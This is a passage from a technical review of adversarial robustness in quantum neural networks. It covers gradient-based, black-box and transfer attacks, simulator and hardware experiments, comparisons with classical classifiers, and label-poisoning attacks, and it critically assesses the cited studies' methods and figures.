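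Real loss functions are curved, and re-uploading makes them more curved. Suppose a circuit inserts one feature ten times in a row, so that the output is cos(10x). At x = 0.1 the output is 0.54. With ε = 0.5, FGSM moves x to 0.6, where the output is 0.96, which favors the correct answer more strongly than before the attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids the overshoot by taking small steps and measuring the slope again after each one:

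$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x^{(k)};\theta),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any feature that has changed by more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With α = 0.05, the same input moves to 0.15 and then to 0.2, where the output is −0.42, so the second step flips the answer. The basic iterative method (BIM), which several studies use, is nearly the same, but PGD often starts from a random point within the limit. For a targeted attack, y becomes the label the attacker wants and the plus sign becomes a minus.

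In a QNN with angle encoding or re-uploading, the parameter-shift rule gives the slope for each gate that carries data. If a feature enters through several gates, the attacker multiplies each gate's slope by the weight on that gate and adds the results.

In amplitude encoding, no gate corresponds to a single feature, because each pixel affects many of the angles in the circuit that prepares the state. Lu and colleagues attacked amplitude-encoded models using automatic differentiation, which tracks derivatives through every step of a simulation. Razavi-Far and colleagues credit them with a parameter-shift version of FGSM, but Lu and colleagues don't describe their attacks on images that way.

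### Attacking the state directly

An attacker who can reach the encoded state looks for the worst state within a given trace distance of the original. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe a version of PGD for this, which for an untargeted attack reads

$$\rho_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal B}\big(\rho_k + \alpha\nabla_\rho L(\rho_k)\big), \qquad \mathcal B = \{\sigma : T(\rho_0,\sigma)\le\epsilon\}.$$

(They print a minus sign, which suits a targeted attack.) After each step, the result must be a valid density matrix and lie inside the ball $\mathcal B$. If a state σ falls outside the ball, a simple way to bring it back is to mix it with the original state $\rho_0$, because the trace distance from $\rho_0$ to $(1-t)\rho_0 + t\sigma$ is exactly t times the distance from $\rho_0$ to σ.

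For a two-class QNN that answers by the sign of Z on one qubit, the smallest successful attack has a formula. The output is linear in ρ, and for an input state that is known exactly, the problem reduces to the geometry of a single qubit, however large the circuit. If the attacker can apply any gate to the state, the smallest trace distance that brings an output y to zero is

$$T_{\min} = \sin\!\big(\tfrac12\arcsin|y|\big).$$

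For y = 0.170 this gives 0.085, the figure found earlier for the single qubit, and for y = 0.5 it gives 0.259. An attacker who can also add noise needs only |y|/2, which is 0.25 for y = 0.5. This equals the limit in Dowling and colleagues' Theorem 1, so no certificate based on the output alone can do better against such an attacker.

Many experiments report fidelity F instead of trace distance. For states known exactly, $T = \sqrt{1-F}$, so a fidelity of 0.90 corresponds to a trace distance of 0.32, even though 0.90 sounds very close.

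### The price of a gradient

For a QNN with 48 encoding gates, computing one gradient takes two circuits per gate, or 96 in total. FGSM needs only one gradient, but PGD with 100 steps needs 100, or 9,600 circuits. At 1,000 shots per circuit, altering one input with PGD takes 9.6 million shots. At an illustrative rate of 1,000 shots a second, a processor would need 2 hours and 40 minutes, excluding time in the queue. The same attack on the 768 encoding angles in Wendlinger and Tscharke's tutorial would take 153,600 circuits.

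Attackers with white-box access to today's small models can avoid this overhead by running the whole attack on an ordinary computer. The overhead matters for circuits too large to simulate, and for attackers who want the gradient of the actual device, including the effects of its noise.

Shot noise makes estimates of that gradient less accurate. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (Catak, Seo and Cali, 2025) gives the variance of a probability p estimated from S shots as p(1 − p)/S. For a slope from the parameter-shift rule, this implies a standard error of up to $1/\sqrt{2S}$, or 0.022 with 1,000 shots per circuit. At that error, a true slope of 0.01 is measured with the wrong sign about a third of the time, and changing that feature contributes on average only about a third as much to the attack as it would if the sign were always right. With 10,000 shots, the sign is wrong about 8%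 of the time.

FGSM is sensitive to such errors because it moves a feature with a slope of 0.01 as far as one with a slope of 0.9. PGD measures the slopes again at every step, so some of the errors cancel out.

Device noise that shrinks every output by the same factor also shrinks every slope by that factor. This doesn't change the slopes' signs, but it makes them harder to measure. If the outputs halve, the attacker needs four times as many shots for the same reliability. Noise that acts unevenly, such as amplitude damping, can also change the signs, so a gradient from an ideal simulator may point in a slightly wrong direction. The parameter-shift rule, applied on the noisy device, still gives the correct slope for that device as long as the noise doesn't depend on the angle being shifted.

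Few studies have tested attacks on quantum models under noise. In *Critical Evaluation of Quantum Machine Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) attacked their models only without noise because their noisy simulator couldn't calculate gradients. The parameter-shift rule would have worked around this software limit, since it needs only the circuit's outputs, but it would have required two noisy simulations per gate.

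### Attacks that see only outputs

A black-box attacker can't simulate the model but may still be able to get its gradient. If each feature is used directly as the rotation angle of a single gate, the attacker can shift that angle by π/2 by submitting an input with the feature shifted by π/2. When the interface returns the average of Z and accepts values this far outside the normal range, two queries per feature are enough to calculate the gradient exactly, apart from shot noise. The attacker needs more queries per feature if the model uses re-uploading, which encodes each feature more than once. The method fails if the interface returns only labels.

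An attacker can also build a surrogate, a model that imitates the target. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the labels it returns, and trains the surrogate to minimise its average loss on these input-label pairs. The attacker then runs PGD on the surrogate and submits the resulting adversarial inputs to the target. This is called a transfer attack. More queries make a better surrogate but cost more.

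Lu and colleagues tested transfer in simulation, without any queries. They trained two classical networks on the same public collection of handwritten digits (MNIST) as the quantum classifier, then made adversarial examples against the classical networks. The examples made using FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, cut the quantum classifier's accuracy from 92% to 52%. The five other combinations of network and attack left it between 57% and 68%. Every attack cut the classical networks' accuracy to about 1% or less, so many of the examples didn't transfer.

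*Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision* (2026) reports a milder effect from the same kind of attack. On adversarial images from an outside convolutional network, again with ε = 0.3, the paper's own QNN was 95.6% accurate under FGSM and 90.5% under PGD. An earlier automatically designed QNN was 84.6% and 81.5% accurate. A transfer attack can fail because the target is robust or because the surrogate imitates it poorly, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

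An attacker who sees only labels can use a decision-only search. The quantum boundary attack starts from a change large enough that the model already gives a wrong answer. It then tries random steps and keeps a step only if the answer stays wrong and the total change gets smaller. When a step fails, the next one is shorter. Razavi-Far and colleagues put the number of queries on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 16 for 8 qubits and 1,024 for 20, before constant factors. Shot noise is a particular problem because most of the search takes place near the decision boundary, where repeated queries with the same input can return different labels.

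Genetic algorithms also work without gradients. The attacker keeps a population of altered images, scores each by how well it misleads the model, and combines and mutates the best to produce the next generation. Each candidate needs one circuit, so 50 candidates over 100 generations would take 5,000 circuits, about half as many as PGD needs with 48 gates. *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* lists two weaknesses: the population can become too uniform to explore further, and separate runs can produce very different adversarial images.

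### Results from simulators

Lu and colleagues ran the first broad set of simulations. Their main models classified 16-by-16 images of digits, using amplitude encoding on eight qubits and extra qubits for the label. A ten-layer circuit distinguished 1 from 9 with 98% accuracy, and a 40-layer circuit classified 1, 3, 7 and 9 with about 92% accuracy.

Three steps of BIM cut the two-class model's accuracy to 15.6% at an average fidelity of 0.923, and one step of FGSM cut it to zero at 0.901. BIM cut the four-class model's accuracy to 23.7% at a fidelity of 0.943. FGSM cut it to zero, but only by changing the states much more, to a fidelity of 0.528.

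Lu and colleagues describe the altered digits they show as almost indistinguishable from the originals, though the changes weren't tiny by other measures. A fidelity of 0.923 corresponds to a trace distance of about 0.28, and with amplitude encoding, the change was at least 28% as long as the image vector. For a 20-layer model, they report that BIM reduced accuracy to zero while the fidelity stayed above 0.73, which they call fairly high. That fidelity corresponds to a trace distance of up to 0.52, at which the best single measurement can tell the original from the altered state about three times in four.

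The attack depended on carefully chosen perturbations. When Lu and colleagues applied random depolarising noise to the encoded states, accuracy fell slowly, roughly in line with fidelity, whereas under attack it collapsed at once. The attack was also much weaker when limited to a separate rotation on each qubit, the kind of change an experimenter could most easily make on a real device. After six steps of BIM, about 14% of the answers were still right, though fidelity had dropped to 0.2.

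They also ran targeted attacks on a four-class model. Three small steps of BIM, aimed at each of the four digits in turn, reduced accuracy to between 0% and 6.6%, at fidelities of about 0.94. In one of their examples, the attack had little to overcome, because the model had given an image of a 1 only a 41% probability of being a 1 before the attack.

Nowmi and colleagues tested whether circuit depth matters. They trained nine-qubit circuits of 2, 5, 10 and 50 layers to recognise ten handwritten digits and 23 families of Android malware, with an ordinary neural layer after the measurement. They report accuracy under attack as a fraction of clean accuracy. Multiplying that fraction by the clean accuracy gives the following accuracies under PGD, in percent.

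| Data | Encoding | Layers | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Angle | 2 | 66 | 32 | 3 |
| Digits | Angle | 50 | 77 | 25 | 3 |
| Digits | Amplitude | 2 | 51 | 14 | 2 |
| Digits | Amplitude | 50 | 93 | 22 | 0 |
| Malware | Angle | 2 | 50 | 19 | 15 |
| Malware | Angle | 50 | 32 | 4 | 1 |
| Malware | Amplitude | 2 | 40 | 13 | 0 |
| Malware | Amplitude | 50 | 67 | 15 | 0 |

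Nowmi and colleagues conclude that shallow, angle-encoded circuits are the most robust. Their results for angle encoding support this at the smaller perturbation budget, probably because a 50-layer circuit that re-uploads the data at every layer also inserts the attacker's change 50 times. For amplitude encoding, the comparison depends on how robustness is measured. At ε = 0.01, the deep circuit lost a larger share of its accuracy than the shallow one but still gave more correct answers, because its initial accuracy was much higher.

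The comparison between encodings isn't fair, though, because the angle-encoded circuits received nine features and the amplitude-encoded ones received 512. If each feature can change by up to 0.01, the whole input can move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.03 with angle encoding and 0.23 with amplitude encoding.

The two-layer angle-encoded model's accuracy on digits halved at ε = 0.01, which is surprising. If the features are used as angles without rescaling, changing all nine by 0.01 in both layers moves the state by at most 0.12 in the 1-norm, where the maximum distance is 2. Either the model's scores for different digits were very close together, or some step outside the circuit magnified the change.

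It's also doubtful that the deep circuits could run on present hardware. With a 1% chance of depolarising noise at each gate, and no attack, the 50-layer amplitude-encoded model's accuracy on digits fell from 93% to about 10%, the same as guessing. The two-layer angle-encoded model still reached 59%.

Catak and colleagues used a much smaller model, with two qubits and four trainable angles, to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. It classified 88% of 100 test points correctly. PGD with ε = 0.5, half the standard deviation of each feature, reduced this to about 71%. FGSM was equally effective on average because their PGD took ten steps of ε/10. If no slope changes sign along the way, these steps end exactly where FGSM's single step does.

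They also changed the encoding angles directly, which barely affected accuracy, raising it by 0.4 percentage points on average over all budgets. They infer that changes to classical inputs are dangerous and changes to the quantum state are not. The experiment can't support that, because they changed the angles with uniform random noise but used the gradient to change the inputs. In this model, the encoding angles are the input features multiplied by a scale factor, so the FGSM attack on the inputs was also a successful attack on the angles. They found a difference between changes chosen to cause errors and random changes, as in Lu and colleagues' test with depolarising noise.

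### Results from quantum processors

The most complete hardware experiment is still an early one, in which Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) trained and attacked classifiers on ten qubits of a 36-qubit chip (*Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*). Their gates were good for the time, with average fidelities above 99.94% for single-qubit gates and 99.4% for two-qubit gates.

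The first task was to distinguish hand scans from breast scans, all shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The circuit had 260 rotation angles, each with a trainable parameter, and 256 of them also encoded a pixel. Ren and colleagues trained the circuit on the chip with the parameter-shift rule, which by their description required about 208,000 circuits to compute the gradients. The trained circuit correctly classified 92% of the 500 training images and 97% of the 100 test images.

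They calculated the adversarial images on an ordinary computer. On the chip, each gradient would have taken 512 circuits, so 100 steps for each of 600 images would have taken about 31 million, roughly 150 times as many as the training. Their procedure climbs the gradient for a set number of steps without projection, so the number and size of the steps limit the change. There is therefore no explicit ε to compare with other studies.

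When they ran 50 of these images on the chip, it misclassified every one, so an attack calculated without noise still worked on a real, noisy device. With only 50 images tested, the true share that the model would get right could be as high as 6%. Not all the wrong answers were confident. For one altered scan of a hand, the output was −0.26, meaning that 63% of the shots favoured the wrong label. A similar circuit that told 0 from 1 with 99% test accuracy also misclassified slightly altered digits.

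The second task used quantum data. Ren and colleagues started the ten qubits in an alternating pattern of 0s and 1s and let them interact for about 400 nanoseconds. Depending on the settings, the pattern either dissolved (a thermal state) or persisted (a localised state). A classifier with 150 trainable angles learned to tell the two states apart almost perfectly.

To attack the classifier, the researchers added three small rotations to each qubit before the interaction and tuned the 30 angles using gradients measured on the chip. Each step needs only 60 circuits, so the whole attack could run on hardware. Of 20 states the classifier had previously got right, it misclassified all ten localised states and five of the ten thermal ones after the attack.

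The attackers kept each angle within 0.5 and checked that the altered states still showed the pattern that defines their class. But the limit on each angle doesn't guarantee a small change to the overall state, because the angles add up across qubits. If all ten qubits were changed by the full 0.5 in the same direction, the trace distance would be 0.96.

Ren and colleagues then retrained the scan classifier from scratch on equal numbers of original and altered images. After about 25 passes, it classified nearly all of both kinds correctly, and its output for the altered hand image changed from −0.26 to +0.18. However, they had made the altered images by attacking the first model, which is an easier test than an attack that recalculates the gradient for the retrained model.

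*Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025) reports a black-box attack on a different kind of machine, which stores each qubit in a charged atom. The classifier distinguished images of 0 from images of 1. The experimenters used a genetic algorithm instead of FGSM because they couldn't differentiate the whole path from image to label. Razavi-Far and colleagues count this as a successful black-box attack on real hardware. They also cite Zhang and colleagues' (2025) robustness benchmark on a superconducting processor.

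*An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (July 2026) examined how well simulated attacks carry over to trapped-ion hardware. The attackers have full access to the model and run projected gradient descent (PGD) on an ideal simulator, so if an attack fails on the machine, the cause is the hardware rather than a poor surrogate model. For each training input, they start with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 and raise it until the model's answer changes or ε reaches 1.0.

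This method finds small changes but tends to leave the altered inputs close to the decision boundary, where device noise and a limited number of shots can easily restore the right answer. A low attack success rate on hardware would therefore not show that the device protects the model, since an attacker could push the inputs further past the boundary.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that adversarial examples exist for trained QNNs and that some work on real processors. They give much weaker evidence of how often attacks would succeed on a larger model, because several tests use two classes and the hardware results come from a few dozen inputs. If the 20 quantum states were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Razavi-Far and colleagues add that many studies report a single run, and that budgets and attack settings vary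 too widely for fair comparison.

Shrinking a picture to 16 by 16 pixels, or a malware record to nine numbers, discards detail that a larger model could use to keep the classes apart, but it also discards fine patterns that an attacker could use. An attack on the nine numbers may not correspond to any change that a malware author could make to a working program. We can't tell from the small models which of these effects is strongest.

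The work required of an attacker would also change with circuit size. Once a circuit is too large to simulate, a white-box attacker has to measure the gradient on a device. With 1,000 encoding angles and slopes of about 0.001, just reducing the error to the size of the slopes takes 500,000 shots per circuit, and one gradient takes a billion. A circuit with barren plateaus would need even more.

Transfer attacks don't require measuring the target's gradients, because the attacker constructs the adversarial input on a surrogate model and sends only the result to the target. If these attacks work as well on large QNNs as they did in Lu and colleagues' simulations, the difficulty of measuring gradients would offer little protection.

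## Are quantum neural networks harder to fool than classical ones?

Under Lu and colleagues' transfer attacks, their quantum classifier kept more than half its accuracy, while the classical networks used as surrogates kept almost none. If that gap holds up, QNNs have an advantage in the case that matters most, because few attackers have a copy of the model they want to fool. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* suggests that early adopters could be protected from attackers who have only classical computers. Dowling and colleagues' guarantees limit attacks on a quantum model but don't compare it to a classical one, so they don't settle the question.

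### Attacks that transfer one way

The main evidence that quantum neural networks are harder to fool comes from simulations in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (West, Erfani and colleagues, 2022). The simulations used amplitude encoding, which fits a full 28-by-28 image into 10 qubits and a 32-by-32 colour image into 12. The smaller images showed digits or clothing, with ten classes of each. The colour tasks were to tell ships from trucks and to decide whether a person in a portrait had black hair. The study compared its main quantum network, which had 200 layers and 6,000 to 7,200 trainable angles, with two classical ones. These were a convolutional network with about a million parameters and ResNet-18, a deeper one with about ten million.

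For each dataset, West and colleagues altered 250 test images with PGD. As the perturbation budget grew, images made against the convolutional network soon fooled both that network and ResNet-18, but the QNN kept reasonable accuracy even at budgets above 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Images made against the QNN fooled both classical networks and, less thoroughly, a 500-layer QNN. FGSM and AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, gave similar results.

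West and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the features each model learns. The changes that fool the classical networks look like fine-grained noise, while those that fool the QNN look like partial edits of the object, such as filling the gap between trouser legs, adding sleeves to a T-shirt, or darkening someone's hair. On this account, classical networks rely on fine patterns that predict the label well but are easy to disturb. The QNN doesn't depend on those patterns, so disturbing them has little effect on it, but adding a faint sleeve misleads both kinds of model.

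They go further and suggest that QNNs may learn "classically intractable" features. Their own models can't be examples of this, because they ran them on ordinary computers. With amplitude encoding, each output is a simple function of the pixels,

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} O_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where the table of numbers O depends only on the trained circuit. For 784 pixels, that is about 615,000 numbers per class, which any laptop can store. The eigenvalues of O lie between −1 and 1, so the circuit can't amplify a faint pattern the way a stack of ordinary network layers can. This smoothness may account for much of the resistance to noise-like changes. A classical model of the same form would share it, and would have made a useful comparison.

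West and colleagues also propose running each input through both kinds of model and treating disagreement as a sign of attack. In a test on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked clothing images, the convolutional network and the 500-layer QNN disagreed on 736 of the attacked images, but also on 227 of the clean ones. If one input in a hundred were an attack, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. West and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the QNN's low accuracy on clean images, which better training might raise. A harder problem is that attacks generated using a QNN can fool both models, and there is no alarm if both give the same wrong label.

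### Transfer in both directions

White-box PGD quickly broke West and colleagues' QNNs, so the advantage they claim applies only to attacks generated using other models. *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* (Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus, 2024) tested whether that advantage extends to QNNs with a different encoding.

They drew 16-by-16 images of four symbols made of bars, such as a minus and a plus, so that anyone could see whether an attack added a meaningful bar or just noise. They trained four models on 1,000 of these images: a re-uploading circuit like the one in Wendlinger and Tscharke's tutorial, an amplitude-encoded circuit of the same size, a small convolutional network, and a classical model they call a Fourier network. All four reached nearly perfect accuracy.

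Wendlinger and colleagues then used PGD with ε = 0.1 to alter 100 images to fool each model, and tested those images on the other three. Attacks transferred in both directions between the re-uploading QNN and the classical models. The most effective attacks were made on the Fourier network and cut the re-uploading QNN's accuracy by 50 percentage points. The amplitude-encoded QNN resisted attacks made on every other model, and attacks made on it fooled none of them.

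Wendlinger and colleagues confirmed only half of West and colleagues' result. Attacks made on classical networks again failed against the amplitude-encoded QNN, but attacks made on that QNN did not fool classical networks, as they had in the earlier study. Attacks also failed to transfer between the two QNNs, so whether a model is quantum can't be what determines whether attacks transfer. In Wendlinger and colleagues' example images, the attack on the amplitude-encoded QNN scattered changes across the whole image, while attacks on the classical networks concentrated them where adding a bar would turn one symbol into another.

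The re-uploading QNN was easier to fool after 100 passes through the data than after 20, both by direct attacks and by attacks from the Fourier network. A small change in a pixel has more effect when the trainable weights on the pixels are larger. Between 20 and 100 passes, an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the input rose from 73 to 106. Penalizing large weights made the QNN more robust and reduced the effect of longer training.

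### A classical model with the form of a QNN

The Fourier network directly computes a partial Fourier series, the same kind of function as a re-uploading QNN's output:

$$g(x) = \sum_{w \in W} a_w\cos(w\cdot x) + b_w\sin(w\cdot x).$$

Each frequency w is a list of 256 numbers, one per pixel, and training adjusts these numbers along with the coefficients $a_w$ and $b_w$. The model is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, so an attacker can compute its gradient by backpropagation.

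Wendlinger and colleagues gave their classical Fourier model only 32 frequencies. Each of the 768 rotations in their quantum neural network (QNN) can add its weight to a frequency, subtract it or leave it out, so the QNN's Fourier series can contain up to $3^{768}$ combinations, or about $10^{366}$. The QNN can't set all their coefficients independently because it has only 1,536 trainable parameters. An attack built on the classical model's 32 frequencies still halved the QNN's accuracy, so the two models must have learned much the same things about these images.

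An attacker without a quantum computer could therefore train a Fourier network on similar data and use it as the surrogate in a transfer attack. The hoped-for protection from attackers with only classical computers fails for at least this QNN. However, the attack was helped by the easy task and because both models learned from the same images. It is not yet known how many frequencies an attacker would need to imitate a circuit too large to simulate.

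### Why the two studies disagree

| | West and colleagues | Wendlinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Amplitude | Re-uploading and amplitude |
| Data | Four public image datasets at full size, two or ten classes | Artificial 16-by-16 images, four classes |
| Quantum circuits | 10 or 12 qubits, 200 to 1,000 layers | 8 qubits, 32 layers |
| Quantum accuracy, no attack | 74% to 92% | Nearly 100% |
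| Classical models | Convolutional networks with about 1 million and 10 million parameters | Convolutional network with 1,024 parameters; Fourier network |
| Training | No comparison of training times or weight penalties | 20 or 100 passes, with and without a weight penalty |

Encoding probably explains the different results on classical-to-quantum transfer, because Wendlinger and colleagues saw attacks both transfer and fail to transfer on the same data with circuits of the same size. But amplitude encoding doesn't always block transfer. Lu and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the adversarial examples made for a convolutional network also fooled their amplitude-encoded classifier. Their perturbation budget was 0.3, three times what Wendlinger and colleagues used in their transfer tests, so resistance at 0.1 may not hold at larger budgets.

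Results for other designs are also mixed. *RobQuNNs* (2024) tested quanvolutional networks, which use small quantum circuits as image filters in front of a classical network. Attacks transferred well between quanvolutional and fully classical networks, and the fully classical network was slightly more robust. But *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* reports that universal perturbations made for classical classifiers failed against quantum ones.

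Attacks made with quantum networks fooled classical networks in one study but not in the other. The reason is hard to identify because the studies differ in image size, number of classes, circuit depth and the classical networks they targeted.

### Are the gradients just hard to use?

A model may seem robust because its gradients are too small or too noisy to guide an attack, which researchers call gradient masking. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this gives a false sense of security, because it hides a weakness without removing it. *QShield* cites an example from classical machine learning, where seven of nine defences published at one conference in 2018 relied on unusable gradients. Researchers then broke six of them completely and the seventh partly.

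Gradient masking can't explain West and colleagues' transfer result, because the transferred attacks used the convolutional network's gradients. Their white-box attacks also succeeded, which shows that the QNN's gradients were usable too. Gradient masking is a more serious concern for experiments on quantum hardware.

In *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a large robustness advantage for a 20-qubit QNN that tells handwritten Qs from Ts. Their attack was partly adapted to the noise because it changed only the 15% of pixels with the largest measured slopes. They scored robustness as the average of $1/(1+e^S)$, where S is how much an attack of a given strength shifts the model's log-odds. The QNN scored over 64 times as high as a classical network with a similar number of parameters,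 though the classical network received smaller images.

The classical network's score was 64 times lower than the QNN's, but the network was only about twice as sensitive, assuming every image is equally sensitive. Under that assumption, the QNN's score of 0.0089 corresponds to S = 4.7, and the classical network's score corresponds to S = 8.9.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the hardware QNN's higher score to noise, which flattens the slopes. But they model the noise as depolarising, which doesn't change an output's sign, so an altered image that flips the noiseless answer also flips the noisy one. Noise can therefore raise the score without making any image harder to misclassify. In noiseless simulations of quantum and classical networks matched in size, the QNN scored higher at five of ten sizes and the classical network at the other five, with both averaging about 0.08. Zhang and colleagues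 contrast these scores with the 0.33 that the hardware QNN reached after training on altered images. Without that training it scored 0.0089, lower than any simulated network, so the comparison doesn't show that noise helped.

The statistical error from a limited number of shots is different, because an attacker can reduce it by running more shots. In *When cheap gradients fail*, Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026) calculated how the number of shots needed grows with the number of features, d. With s shots per feature, the squared error of the whole gradient is proportional to d/s. To keep the gradient's direction equally accurate, s must grow in proportion to d, so the total number of shots, ds, grows as $d^2$. If the attacker's budget, measured as the length of the change, grows as $\sqrt d$, an error in direction weakens the attack more, and the total grows as $d^{5/2}$.

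In simulations with up to 784 features, the slopes shrank as the number of features, d, grew, and the total number of shots (runs of the circuit) rose as $d^3$. At that rate, doubling an image's width and height quadruples the features and multiplies the shots by 64. For a classical network of any size, computing a gradient takes at most about five times as much computation as making a prediction. Li and colleagues also ran the attack on an IBM processor, using 4-qubit circuits and 12 features, and the results were within a few percent of the simulation.

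Li and colleagues stress that this protects only models whose circuits are too large to simulate. Their own circuits and those of West and colleagues are small enough to simulate. Li and colleagues also reason that a black-box attacker needs at least as many resources as a white-box one. That is true of attackers who measure the target's gradient, but the attack from the Fourier network didn't need that gradient.

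### Lower accuracy and weak attacks

West and colleagues' 200-layer QNN classified 74% of clothing images correctly without an attack, against 93% for the convolutional network. A model that doesn't use fine detail will make more mistakes on clean images, but changes to that detail will also disturb it less, so this limitation could explain both the QNN's lower accuracy and its resistance to attack. Khatun, Karim and Usman (2026) also report lower accuracy alongside resistance in *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection*. Their amplitude-encoded QNN reached about 80% accuracy on ten digits and was fooled by white-box FGSM, but it largely withstood FGSM images made against a classical network. They did not test stronger or adapted attacks. Low accuracy can't fully explain the resistance, because Wendlinger and colleagues' amplitude-encoded QNN resisted transferred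 attacks while being almost perfectly accurate.

Weak attacks are a bigger problem for the results in *Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision* (January 2026). In a two-class digit test with ε = 0.3, white-box PGD cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 99% to 14%. The accuracy of the paper's QNN, which was trained with small random changes to its inputs, fell only from 98% to 89%.

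Another QNN in the same comparison was 85% accurate under PGD but only 63% under FGSM and 64% under BIM, which is nearly identical to PGD. PGD takes more steps than FGSM, so it should be the stronger attack. The PGD procedure printed in the paper may explain why it was weaker. Each step moves every pixel by the full budget, so a pixel can only be at its original value or at one of the two limits, and the second step can undo the first.

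The attack budgets may not be comparable either. The QNNs receive pixels as angles from 0 to 2π, so a budget of 0.3 is less than 5% of that range. If the convolutional network's pixels ran from 0 to 1, the same budget allowed changes of up to 30% of the range. The images were also tiny, at most 4 by 4 pixels for the quantum models.

The QNNs found by architecture search largely withstood the paper's transfer attacks, which were generated on a separate convolutional network. The same attacks cut the accuracy of the convolutional network used for comparison to 28% with FGSM and 5% with PGD. Attacks tend to transfer best between similar models, so this test was hardest on the comparison network. A fairer test would also use attacks generated on a second QNN or a Fourier network. None of the attacks was adapted to the random input changes, for instance by averaging the gradient over many of them.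 The test on an IBM processor measured accuracy without an attack.

*QShield* tested a hybrid network against both standard attacks and attacks designed for it, and the results differed. The hybrid adds random noise to each image and combines the prediction of a ResNet-18 with the output of a small quantum circuit. Under standard attacks at their default settings, it was harder to fool than a matched ResNet-18 in 94 of 96 comparisons. Under 30 attacks designed for the hybrid, its average lead in worst-case accuracy was only 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

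Even that remaining lead did not come from the quantum circuit. A classical network trained with the same input noise was just as robust. The step that passed data to the circuit erased the information about the image, so the circuit's output was random. A second hybrid, which put a re-uploading circuit on top of a network trained on adversarial examples, showed no gradient masking, but after training its circuit had almost no influence on the answer.

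### Using a QNN to attack classical systems

If attacks made on a QNN also fool classical networks, an attacker could train a QNN on public data and use it as the surrogate in a transfer attack on a classical classifier they know nothing about. In West and colleagues' simulations, this worked against both the convolutional network and ResNet-18.

An attacker might gain little from using a QNN to make adversarial images, since images made against the convolutional network also fooled ResNet-18. A QNN would be worth using only against targets that classical surrogates can't fool, such as a filter that removes noise-like changes. Adversarial training, an existing defence, also seems to work against quantum-made attacks. Convolutional networks that West and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples kept high accuracy on attacked clothing images. Quantum-made changes also move a picture towards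 another class, so a large enough change alters the correct label instead of fooling the network, as when a T-shirt gains clearly visible long sleeves.

The source model also may not need to be quantum. West and colleagues note that classical networks trained on adversarial examples yield similarly meaningful changes. In Wendlinger and colleagues' tests, attacks made on the re-uploading QNN fooled the Fourier network more often when training had penalised large weights more strongly. Both observations suggest that attacks transfer well when the source model relies on broad, stable features, and an attacker can train a classical model to rely on such features.

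For now, such an attacker would simulate the QNN anyway. West and colleagues estimate that their 200-layer circuit needs between 1,000 and 10,000 gates, and amplitude damping severely reduced its accuracy in their noisy simulations. If a future QNN were too large to simulate, an attacker using it as a tool would have to make the many measurements that Li and colleagues describe, whereas a classical surrogate provides each gradient with about as much computation as a few predictions.

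## How can a model be corrupted before it is put to use?

An attacker who can tamper with the training data, the circuit or the compiler can deliberately introduce mistakes into a model, whereas an adversarial example exploits mistakes the model learned during normal training. Some of these attacks damage the model so badly that the user soon notices. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears.

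### False labels

The simplest way to poison training data is to change labels and leave the images alone. Random label changes do little harm to some QNNs. When Nowmi and colleagues flipped half of the labels on their training digits, a 50-layer amplitude-encoded QNN still classified about 90% of test digits correctly, against 48% for a classical network. They attribute this kind of resilience partly to the QNNs' low accuracy without an attack, but this QNN was 93% accurate without one. It may have had too few parameters to memorise the false labels. *Superior resilience to poisoning and amenability to unlearning in quantum machine learning* (2025) also reports that quantum models had an advantage over classical ones, in tests that flipped labels and replaced features with random numbers.

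Carefully chosen false labels do far more damage. QUID, an attack by Kundu and Ghosh (2024), in *Adversarial Data Poisoning Attacks on Quantum Machine Learning in the NISQ Era*, picks them by comparing encoded quantum states. The attacker decides which examples to relabel and runs the encoding circuit on each one. Its new label is the class whose untouched examples are farthest away on average:

$$y_i' = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{j\in D_c}\|\rho_i-\rho_j\|_F.$$

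Here $D_c$ is the set of untouched examples in class c, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ gives the Hilbert–Schmidt distance between density matrices rather than unitaries. For pure states, this distance is √2 times the trace distance, so both pick the same label, but the Frobenius norm is quicker to calculate.

Kundu and Ghosh tested QUID on small QNNs with four classes, 700 training examples and eight features per image. The table gives test accuracy (%) on four digits in a simulation with a 5% error probability after each gate.

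| Share of labels changed | Random flipping | QUID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| 10% | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| 30% | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 89.9 | 31.6 |
| 70% | 53.3 | 1.0 |

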